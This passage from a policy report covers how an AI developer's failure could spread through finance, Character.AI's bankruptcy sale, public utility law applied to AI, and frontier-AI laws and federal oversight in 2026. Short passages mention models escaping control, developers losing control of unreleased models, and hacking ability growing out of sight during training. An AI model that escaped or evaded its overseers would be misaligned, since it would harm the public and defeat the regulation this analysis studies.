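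The type of debt matters as well as the amount. Lehman had roughly $30 of assets for every dollar of shareholders' money, so a fall of about 3 percent in their value could wipe out the shareholders' money. It also borrowed much of its money through overnight loans, which lenders could refuse to renew the next morning. Data centre loans usually last for years. Microsoft and Amazon have large profits from other businesses, but Oracle and CoreWeave would have more trouble absorbing a loss.

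The $96 billion figure is also out of date and omits a lot. In November 2026 the Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion. It expected them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Only part of this relates to OpenAI, and a long lease on a data centre is much less dangerous than an overnight loan. Still, the total is too large to support the argument that there is little to worry about.

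Nobody knows exactly who would bear the losses. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Federal Reserve officials have warned that their data may miss some of the risk to banks (International Business Times, *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks*, 2026). For example, a bank may have lent nothing to OpenAI but a lot to a private fund that lends to data centres. Losses on US mortgages were also hard to trace in 2008, which made banks afraid to lend to one another.

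Companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange lost more than $4 trillion of value in a week in November 2026, a partial test of whether losses would spread. Prices partly recovered, and the Bank of England saw little effect on other markets. But these losses fell on shareholders, who cannot demand their money back from a company, and defaults on loans could do more damage.

On this evidence, OpenAI's failure would probably hurt its suppliers and investors badly without causing a banking crisis like that of 2008. A collapse in overall AI spending would be more dangerous, but rescuing OpenAI would be a poor response because the losses would be spread across many other companies. Regulators would do better to make sure beforehand that banks hold enough capital against their AI loans.

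### What happened to Character.AI

Character.AI runs chatbots that act as companions or fictional characters. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion, but it faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, and on October 12, 2026, it announced that it was bankrupt, as Futurism reported. It is much smaller than OpenAI, and its users wanted company or entertainment more than help with essential work. Its bankruptcy still shows what can happen to a service and its data when an AI company runs out of money.

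US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the sale of its assets. In early December, a buyer won the auction for Character.AI's platform with a bid of more than $32 million, but the court still has to approve it. The company announced that the service will continue and users' data will go to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

The chats were one of the most sensitive things for sale. People tell companion chatbots about their health, relationships and loneliness, and Character.AI's users had not chosen to share this with a buyer. In November, TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' chats. If a sale would break the company's own privacy policy, bankruptcy law gives users some protection by requiring the court to appoint an independent person to advise it on their interests. But many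 privacy policies allow the company to transfer data if someone buys the business.

If the court approves the sale, Character.AI's users will keep their service without the use of public funds, though investors who bought in at the peak will probably lose nearly all their money. This would be much harder to repeat with a large developer. Few companies could afford to run OpenAI's models, and most of those that could are competitors, such as Google, so a sale might leave customers with fewer suppliers.

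### Planning for a large developer's failure

A bank's living will has to explain which parts of the bank must keep running and how. An AI developer could write a similar plan, starting with a list of the customers who would suffer serious harm if its models suddenly became unavailable. The list would include a hospital that uses a model to prioritise urgent scans, but not someone who uses the same model to plan holidays. Because the developer would only need to keep serving the customers on the list, it could run far fewer machines in an emergency than it does normally.

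The plan would then need money. If, for illustration, serving the essential customers cost $200 million a month and the slowest of them needed six months to switch suppliers, the developer would have to set aside $1.2 billion in a trust that its other creditors could not touch. This would be tiny next to OpenAI's purchase commitments. The money could also come from insurance or from a fund to which all the large developers contributed.

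Most developers run their models on someone else's computers, so they would need agreements with their cloud providers too. A bankrupt company can usually keep its contracts, but it has to pay for what it uses from then on. The plan could give essential customers first claim on the remaining computing power and name a second cloud provider that already had a copy of the model and had tested it. Using that copy would require people who know how to run the model, so the plan would include bonuses for key engineers who agreed to stay.

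Security would also matter more than in most bankruptcies. Creditors normally want to sell assets to the highest bidder, but price alone should not decide who gets a model that can find and exploit software flaws. The plan would specify who may hold the model file and who must approve a sale, and it would fund the staff and systems that detect misuse. Some models should stay offline, possibly including dangerous ones with few essential users.

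Customers would need time to export their data in a format that another company's product could read. The plan would set a date after which the developer would delete any remaining data, and would bar a buyer from using old conversations for new purposes without permission. A regulator could make the developer rehearse the plan once a year, for example by moving a few willing customers to the backup provider for a day.

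Keeping an essential service running does not require saving the firm's shareholders. When the British energy supplier Bulb failed in 2021, the government lent money to court-appointed administrators, who kept about 1.5 million homes supplied until a competitor took over the customers. Bulb's owners lost their investment. A government could do the same for an AI developer by lending only enough to run essential services and requiring repayment before other creditors. Shareholders would take the first losses and other lenders the next, whether or not the service continued.

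A rescue of the whole company would be harder to justify. It would protect investors who took a risk in the hope of a large profit, and would encourage others to lend to the next developer without examining the risk closely. A government might still choose a rescue if it had no other way to keep hospitals or the military running. If a developer had a tested plan for avoiding a sudden shutdown, and the money to carry it out, it could no longer threaten a shutdown to demand a rescue.

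## Public utility law and its application to AI

A public utility is a private business that provides an essential service under special duties, such as serving all customers on fair terms. Its regulators can decide whom it must serve and what it may charge. Financial regulators can make a supplier prepare for disruption, but they do not make those decisions.

### The grain elevators of Chicago

In the 1870s, farmers in seven or eight western states sent their grain to the east coast through Chicago. The grain went from railway cars to ships by way of elevators, huge warehouses between the tracks and the harbour. By 1874 nine firms controlled the city's 14 elevators. Each January they published the storage prices they had agreed on among themselves.

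An Illinois law of 1871 capped the charge for storing grain at two cents a bushel for the first 30 days. It also required grain elevator owners to get a licence, publish their prices and charge every customer the same. Munn & Scott charged more than the cap and had no licence, so a court fined it $100. The firm appealed, arguing that the state had taken its property without due process of law.

In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court upheld a state law that capped what grain elevators could charge for storage. Chief Justice Morrison Waite relied on Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, who had written that property is no longer purely private once it is "affected with a public interest". One of Hale's examples was a port with a single wharf, whose owner could charge only a reasonable price because every ship had to use it. Waite thought the elevator firms were in a similar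 position, because they stood in the "gateway of commerce" and together might have a "virtual" monopoly. He added that an owner who disliked the rules could leave the business.

### How the state's power widened

For decades after *Munn*, courts struck down price controls on businesses they considered ordinary. vLex's *Nebbia v. New York 291 U.S. 502 (1934)* recounts that in 1932 the Supreme Court still listed the dairyman, along with the grocer and the butcher, among the plainly private trades.

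A year later New York set up a Milk Control Board, which fixed the price of milk in shops at nine cents a quart. Legislators wanted to stop price-cutting that left farmers with less than their costs and threatened the milk supply. Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, sold two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for 18 cents, and the state convicted him of selling milk below the fixed price.

The US Supreme Court upheld Nebbia's conviction in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934) by five votes to four. It agreed with Nebbia that dairies were not public utilities and that nobody had a monopoly, but held that there was "no closed class or category" of businesses whose prices a state could control. A state needed only an adequate reason and a method that was neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. Tushnet (2022), in *Nebbia*, notes that later commentators saw the opinion as a basis for the decisions after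 1937 that allowed extensive economic regulation.

A legislature that wanted to control the price of AI models would therefore not have to prove that any developer had a monopoly. Courts would still require that the permitted price let the developer earn a reasonable return. The facts that mattered in *Munn* are still a good place to start on the separate question of whether price control would be wise.

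### The features that utilities share

OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he expects intelligence to become a utility like electricity or water. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) examines what that would mean in law. Governments have applied utility rules to railways, telephones, banks, insurers and the blacksmiths who shoed horses, and Sitaraman finds that these businesses tend to share several features.

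Public utilities usually provide services that people use for other activities, such as electricity to run lights and machines. Customers generally cannot resell these services, which gives the provider power over the customer. Competition is also limited, for one or more reasons. The industry may be a natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply everyone more cheaply than two could, as with water pipes. A service may become more useful as more people join it, or customers may find it too expensive to switch. Some companies also have to connect with one another to provide the service at all, as postal services do across borders.

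Sitaraman stresses that lawmakers compared a new business with the ones they already regulated and looked for similarities, and never treated these features as a checklist. Fire insurance, for example, had many sellers and no network of pipes or tracks. But almost everyone needed it and insurers set their premiums from an agreed schedule, so in 1914 the Supreme Court let Kansas regulate those premiums.

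A test based on resemblance to public utilities can adapt to new industries, but it is easy to pass. Accounting software is an input to other work and is inconvenient to replace, yet few people would call it a utility. The test works best for comparing the layers of AI supply and deciding which traditional utility duties suit each layer.

### The duty to serve

A utility must generally serve anyone in its area who pays and follows reasonable rules, and it often needs a regulator's permission to stop service. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) traces a related duty to English innkeepers in the fourteenth century.

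The duty to serve everyone suits cloud computing fairly well, because a cloud company rents out standard machines and has little reason to care what a lawful customer does with them. It suits chipmaking less well, because if TSMC cannot make enough chips, ordering it to serve everyone does not produce more of them, and a regulator has to decide which customers wait.

Public utility law is least suited to models with dangerous abilities. A strict duty to serve would have made Anthropic sell Mythos to anyone who could pay. Ramzanali and Rajan want neutrality rules for AI developers to include exceptions for unlawful activity, security risks and the AI efforts of hostile countries. These exceptions are necessary, but broad enough that a developer could cite safety when its real reason was to hurt a competitor. A regulator would need enough expertise to tell whether a safety claim was genuine.

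A utility can have a duty to serve a customer without having to permit every use. An electricity company must connect a factory, but it does not have to change its voltage to suit one machine. If Anthropic had been under such a duty, the Pentagon could have demanded the same model as other customers. To remove Anthropic's limits on military uses, it would also have had to persuade the regulator that those limits were unreasonable.

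### Equal treatment

Non-discrimination rules require a company to treat similar customers alike, including its own subsidiaries. The dispute over Windsurf, a coding assistant that relied heavily on Claude, shows why some people want such a rule for AI developers. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Within a month Anthropic, which had its own coding assistant, gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off access to some Claude models. Anthropic said it was saving its capacity for lasting partnerships, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

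Ramzanali and Rajan would forbid a developer that sells access to its models from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers on access, speed, price or quality. The developer could still charge more for a faster service if it offered that service on the open market. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, make a similar case and point out that the leading developers now compete with start-ups that depend on them.

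It is hard to decide which customers are similar. A start-up that is about to join a developer's main competitor is arguably different from one that is not, although telephone companies have to connect their competitors' calls. The harm to Windsurf seems to have been temporary. Some users left, but by late 2025 the product offered more than 20 models, with one based on Claude as the default. By then, OpenAI's purchase had fallen through and another company had bought Windsurf.

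Equal treatment may matter more for cloud computing and chips. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission investigation which found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips so that it could supply an AI developer it had partnered with. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* suggests that chip designers and manufacturers should have to serve customers equally, at least until supply improves. But such favouritism is hard to police, because slower service is less obvious than a cut-off and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they need.

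### Fair prices

Regulators often set a utility's prices with a formula:

Allowed revenue = operating costs + (rate of return × capital invested)

Operating costs here include taxes and depreciation. Suppose an electricity company spends $300 million a year on these costs, has $1 billion invested in wires and power stations, and may earn 8 percent a year on that investment. It may collect $380 million a year. If it sells 4 billion kilowatt-hours in that year, the price is 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

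Regulators can set electricity prices to recover fixed costs because wires last for decades and demand changes slowly. An AI model, however, may be out of date within a year. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on training a model and expects customers to use a quadrillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. It would need to charge $2 per million tokens to recover the training cost. If a better model appears and customers use only half as much, it would need to charge $4. A regulator would have to guess demand, and the developer might retire the model before the hearings were over.

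Price caps on chips would also work badly in a shortage, because whoever bought a chip at the capped price could resell it for more. For cloud computing, a milder rule would be enough at first. Companies could set their own prices but would have to publish them and apply them to everyone, as the Illinois elevators did. This would make it harder for Google, for instance, to rent machines to its own AI teams on better terms than to their competitors.

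### Separate lines of business

In 1906 Congress stopped railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, so they would have no reason to favour their own freight. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* would apply the same idea to the cloud by separating it from models and applications. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzanali estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud market, and all three also make models. A ban on owning both businesses is easier to enforce than a rule requiring equal treatment, because a regulator does not have to examine each deal.

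However, separation could reduce competition between models. Google's other businesses help pay for Gemini, one of the few serious alternatives to ChatGPT and Claude, and an independent Gemini might struggle to raise enough money. Separating models from applications would be harder still. OpenAI uses income from ChatGPT to fund its next models and learns from how people use the product. Narechania and Sitaraman also accept that combining chips and cloud may have benefits, so they would let regulators permit that combination for now.

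### Interconnection

Illinois required railways to let grain warehouses connect to their tracks. Later, US telephone companies had to carry one another's calls and let customers keep their numbers when they switched companies. These rules mattered because a telephone that reaches only one company's customers is much less useful.

AI models do not need to reach each other in this way, since a person who uses Claude loses nothing if a friend uses ChatGPT. Interconnection rules would be useful for AI because they could make it easier to switch suppliers. A common API would let a business send the same request to another developer's model without rewriting its software, though staff would still have to check that the new model made acceptable decisions. Similar rules could make it easier to move data between clouds, or to run software written for Nvidia's chips on another company's chips.

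Narechania and Sitaraman go further and consider requiring competitors to train a shared model while each keeps its own data. This would help developers with less data, but a flaw in the shared model could harm all their customers at once, and each developer would have less reason to pay for improvements.

### Reliability and universal access

Utility regulators can make a company keep spare capacity, report outages and restore service to hospitals before shopping centres. These rules suit cloud companies and could suit AI developers too. Regulators could require a developer to give longer notice before retiring a model, warn customers before changing its behaviour, and reserve some computing power for essential users. However, each old model kept in service occupies machines that could run a newer one. Chipmakers need such rules less, because a chip that a customer already owns keeps working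 when its maker's operations are disrupted.

Universal access means extending a service to people who are unprofitable to serve, such as telephone customers in remote villages. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* (2024) argues that some AI capabilities are so important for taking part in public life that everyone should have affordable access to them. India's government has a similar aim, and the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026) states that AI should not remain limited to a few companies, institutions or countries.

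Price may not be the main obstacle, though, since the basic versions of several chatbots are free. A cheaper subscription does little for a pupil who has no internet connection or whose language the model handles badly. Funding rural broadband or better language data could help these pupils more.

### Whether AI models resemble a utility

Models are inputs to many products, and access to a closed model is a service. Open-weight models are more like goods, because anyone can download the files, keep a copy, and run it for as long as suitable machines are available. Chips are also goods, so they resemble utilities less than Nvidia's large market share might suggest. Cloud computing resembles a utility most closely, because many businesses need the service, a few firms dominate it, and leaving a provider can be difficult.

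The main way AI models differ from a public utility is that their developers compete for customers. Their costs are typical of a natural monopoly, since training a model is expensive and answering one more request is cheap. Ramzanali and Rajan report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together took 88 percent of business spending on APIs in 2025. But customers have moved between them, and OpenAI's share fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27 percent two years later, when Anthropic had 40 percent. In August 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, called competition among developers "pretty ferocious" and saw greater antitrust risks in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

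Prices support Ferguson's view. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in 2023 and $1.25 for the much better GPT-5 in 2025. Its contracts with universities have also become much cheaper. The Chicago elevator firms agreed on their prices with one another, and there is no public evidence that AI developers do. New companies can still enter the market if they have billions of dollars; SpaceXAI, for example, began as a start-up in 2023. Customers with enough machines can run an open-weight model themselves, as one European hospital did with Qwen.

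There are two reasons for caution. OpenAI and Anthropic have lost billions of dollars, so investors may be partly subsidizing today's low prices. Computing power is scarce at times, as Anthropic's customers found in the spring of 2026. In a general shortage, any developer with spare computing power would gain some of the power that grain elevator owners had over farmers at harvest time.

Ramzanali and Rajan add that frequent changes in the leading developer may not protect customers. They describe a possible "serial monopoly", in which each developer dominates for a few months after a major release and uses that time to damage companies that depend on it. This could happen, but the Windsurf case is a weak example because Windsurf could offer its users other models. For now, most model supply looks more like a concentrated industry with real competition than like a monopoly utility such as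 a water company.

### The case against utility rules

Utility regulation can protect established companies from cheaper newcomers. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the state had punished a grocer for selling milk below the minimum price. The Oklahoma law in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932) kept new firms out of the ice business unless they could show that the public needed more ice. Licences for AI developers could also shut out newcomers, because OpenAI and Google can afford years of hearings that a start-up could not. Rules that force a company to share its advantages may also discourage it from investing, as the Supreme Court warned in *Verizon v. Trinko*, a 2004 telephone case.

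Narechania and Sitaraman reply that sensible rules can help newcomers. When US regulators stopped telephone companies from favouring their own services, internet businesses could build on the network without fear that its owner would squeeze them out. They also reject the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, arguing that the market concentration beneath the models is fairly stable even though the models change quickly. Waiting, they argue, gives the largest companies time to gain enough political power to block rules. Antitrust law is a slow alternative, since the government has to bring a separate case against each company after the harm has begun.

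This reply makes a convincing case for equal-treatment and reliability rules in the cloud. It also supports modest rules on notice and unfair cut-offs for large AI developers, which would not require price-setting and could exempt start-ups. It does not justify setting model prices while they are falling. Many of the proposals come from people at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, where Sitaraman and Ramzanali both work, so their agreement should not count as several independent opinions.

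Someone would have to enforce the rules. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a new law to a Federal Trade Commission regulation because they expect companies to challenge a regulation in court. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that Congress should create an expert agency, because the government keeps stretching laws written for other industries and purposes. The government did this when it used export controls to shut down Fable 5.

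### Public options

A public option is a service that the government provides alongside private ones, as public universities operate alongside private ones. It gives customers an alternative without setting private companies' prices. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal propose that the US government build its own data centres, train models on them and hire the experts to do so. They think the existing federal programme that gives researchers computing power is too small and too reliant on private companies.

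A public cloud for researchers would be much easier to sustain than a public frontier model, which would need enormous spending every year to keep up. But a public model could be useful without being at the frontier. Schools could fall back on a year-old model if their supplier raised its prices. Kapur and Narayanan (2026), in *On Building and Funding Public AI, Governments Must Be Tactical, but Remain Flexible*, warn governments against thinking of AI only as infrastructure, and a public data centre would indeed achieve little if no public service knew how to use it.

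### Why a utility is not a state actor

Metropolitan Edison, a private company regulated by the state, supplied electricity to part of Pennsylvania. When it cut off Catherine Jackson's power over unpaid bills, she argued that the Constitution entitled her to notice, a hearing and a chance to pay first. Those rights apply against the government, so Jackson had to show that the company was a state actor, meaning a person or company that US courts hold to constitutional limits as if it were the government.

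In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co* (1974), the US Supreme Court ruled against Jackson, a customer who had challenged the company's decision to cut off her electricity without a hearing. The Court accepted that the state regulated the company heavily and assumed that it had a monopoly, but held that neither fact was enough to treat the company's decision as the state's. That required a "sufficiently close nexus" between the state and the decision. The state's utility commission had approved the company's general terms, which allowed it to cut off customers who did not pay, but had not ordered it to do so without a hearing. The Court also found that supplying electricity was not a power that traditionally belonged only to the state. Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that private companies in such fields must "behave in many ways like a governmental body" (Casebriefs, *Jackson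 v. Metropolitan Edison Co*).

Later courts have mostly followed the majority. *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982, reprinted in edited form in Oxford University Press, 2013) concerned New York nursing homes that moved patients to cheaper care. The state regulated the homes extensively and paid many of the bills, but the Court held that the decisions to move patients were private. In 2019 the Court also held that a non-profit running New York's public-access television channels was a private actor, even though the city had chosen it to run them.

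Government ownership can make a company subject to constitutional limits. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that a city-owned utility in Memphis had to give customers a fair way to dispute a bill before cutting them off, which is close to what Jackson had asked for. In 1995 the Court treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government for free-speech purposes, because Congress had created it for public ends and the government permanently controlled its board. A small public shareholding in an AI developer would probably not make the developer subject to these limits.

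Suppose Congress made OpenAI a public utility and OpenAI then closed a clinic's account without warning. The clinic could complain to the regulator that OpenAI had broken its duty to give notice, and the regulator could order OpenAI to restore the account. But the clinic could not sue OpenAI for violating the Constitution. If a federal official had ordered the closure, the clinic could bring a constitutional claim against the government. A government-run AI service would owe its users constitutional duties even without such an order.

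A private utility also keeps constitutional rights. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that New York could not stop Consolidated Edison, a regulated electricity company, from enclosing leaflets about public controversies with customers' bills. An AI developer with utility status could still criticise the government in public, and the government could not lawfully punish it for doing so.

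## Laws that single out the largest AI developers

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that single out AI developers mainly by how much computing power they used to train a model. These laws require the largest developers to explain how they manage dangerous models and to report serious incidents. Public utility law, by contrast, covers companies based on what they supply and whether their customers have a choice.

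### Four kinds of threshold

Lawmakers usually use a threshold, such as a minimum level of revenue, to decide which companies a rule covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the state's governor, compared four kinds of threshold.

| What the threshold measures | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Revenue or number of staff | Can spare small companies | Small companies can build powerful models |
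| The cost of the model | Training compute | Developers can estimate it before training | A poor guide to risk |
| The model's abilities | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Close to the danger itself | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of business users | Close to the harm from wide use | Nobody knows it until after release |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. A common rule of thumb is:

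Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data

A model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the model) and 30 trillion tokens of training data would need about 9 × 10^25 operations to train, just under the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. A developer can calculate this before training, so it knows early which rules will apply.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend a threshold that matches the purpose of the law. Lawmakers should look at what a model can do if they want to prevent misuse, and at how many people use it and for what if they want to prevent large-scale disruption. They advise against relying on compute alone, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less of it. At most, compute could serve as a simple first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

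Outsiders also need a way to check who is covered. New York City once let employers decide whether its law on hiring software applied to them, and few published the audits the law called for.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The law, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

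SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law's fines apply only to large ones.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties and sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for developers.

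| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million for the fuller duties | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
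| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further on audits. From 2028 it requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the first such requirement in any state. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that legislators in California and New York included outside evaluations in earlier drafts and then dropped them.

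The state fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $19 billion in early 2026, or more than $2 million an hour, so it could earn enough to pay California's largest fine in about half an hour. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be $570 million.

SB 53 also covers a narrow range of harms. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident in which a model helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Outages are not included, so if a hospital relied on a model to find urgent scans and 60 patients died because the developer had withdrawn it, those deaths would not count as a catastrophe. Even the theft of a frontier model generally has to be reported only if it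 results in death or injury.

### The EU's systemic-risk models

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a panel of scientists can alert it to such models.

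Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a model. As Bommasani and colleagues summarised it in 2025, the list includes the number of parameters, the size of the training data, the cost of training and the results of capability tests. It also includes the number of registered end users and the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users there.

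The number of business users is the closest any of these laws comes to measuring dependence, but it shows only how many firms use a model. A translation model could have 10,000 business customers that would all find a replacement within an hour, while a model for planning radiotherapy might have only 40 hospital customers, none of which could treat patients without it. Annex XIII gives the Commission some discretion, so it could still take the hospitals into account, but the 10,000-user presumption would not apply to the model they use.

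A developer whose model falls into the category must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. Under the Act's definition, these include serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which the voluntary code says developers should report within two days. If a fault in a model knocked out a power company, the developer could therefore have to tell European regulators under a rule that has no equivalent in SB 53. It probably would not have to report a planned retirement of the same model, since nothing would have malfunctioned.

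### Developers that fall between the tests

DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, shocked investors in January 2025 with R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Bommasani and colleagues list R1 among their examples of frontier models. By DeepSeek's own figures, the base model under R1 used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Both thresholds therefore excluded a model that a capability test would probably have covered.

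A well-funded start-up that trains an enormous model before it sells anything meets California's compute threshold but not its revenue threshold, so it does not have to publish a safety framework.

A larger gap appeared in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a forum post about the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models practise tasks. SB 53 counts that stage too, so several of the most capable models of 2026 appear to fall outside its definition of a frontier model.

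Anthropic probably remains covered as a company. It has far more than $500 million in revenue, and one commenter on the post thought its Mythos and Fable models had used more compute than the others. But the duty to publish risk assessments applies to each model separately, so Anthropic would be publishing them voluntarily for any model under the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

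### Federal testing and the proposed watchdog

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the White House considered an executive order that would have required developers to prove that models with major security implications were safe before releasing them. The order Trump signed on June 2 was much weaker. CSIS describes it as a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government could still stop a model by other means, and ten days after Trump signed the order, it used export controls to shut down Fable 5.

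By July officials were considering a permanent watchdog. Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design one modelled on Finra, a private body that oversees US brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed something similar. A board of independent technical experts would review models, and developers would pay for the staff and computing power. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both praised the idea.

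An industry-funded body could hire people whom a government department could not afford, and it could keep up with new models better than a legislature can. But Finra has power over brokers because US law generally makes them join it before they can deal with the public. A president cannot create a similar duty for AI developers by signing an order. The SEC is an odd supervisor for this work, since it has no particular expertise in biological weapons or hacking. *Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026) draws the lesson from financial regulation that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

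In late July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a Finra-style body. Officials circulated a draft order to create one, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By early December, there was no public sign that they had revived it.

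Trump chose a voluntary accord instead, which he signed at the White House on September 29 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Musk. The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check that the controls work, and have a board committee review the findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*). The text suggests that Congress might later turn its steps into law.

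### The fight over a federal law

Members of Congress have drafted several bills, but none has become law. A bipartisan House draft in June would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, senators were negotiating a stronger bill. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that it would legally require developers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, known as a duty of care, and let the government block unsafe models. Like the House draft, it would override state laws. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

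Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in a letter to Senate leaders that September. The groups wrote that developers had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. They asked for government-set safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go beyond federal law.

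Supporters of a single national law reply that different rules in every state would be expensive and confusing. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026) makes this case for the libertarian Cato Institute. The argument is a good one against the hundreds of other AI bills in state legislatures, but it is weaker against laws for frontier developers, which closely resemble one another. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day deadline as well. SB 53 also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted.

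In 2023 OpenAI called for the government to license powerful models. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers restrain themselves by adopting "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A developer would not go past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but he warned that pretraining loss has drawbacks. For example, it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model could become much better at hacking without its pretraining loss changing. In early December the limits were still a proposal.

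In 2025, Anthropic proposed a transparency framework as a model for state, federal or international law that would require only the largest developers to explain their safety practices. CSIS compared nine frameworks, found Anthropic's to be one of the lightest, and was surprised that it left out measures to prevent model theft. Anthropic now also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the same sort of access as its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators would check its safety practices and report incidents.

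That would answer part of the critics' complaint, and it could happen much sooner than the first Illinois audits. But Anthropic chooses the evaluators and can end the arrangement, while the groups behind the letter want audits that a developer cannot refuse. CSIS notes that companies that prefer flexible rules don't necessarily want to do less about safety. Under such rules, though, the public has to trust them to continue their safety work.

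### What the public can find out

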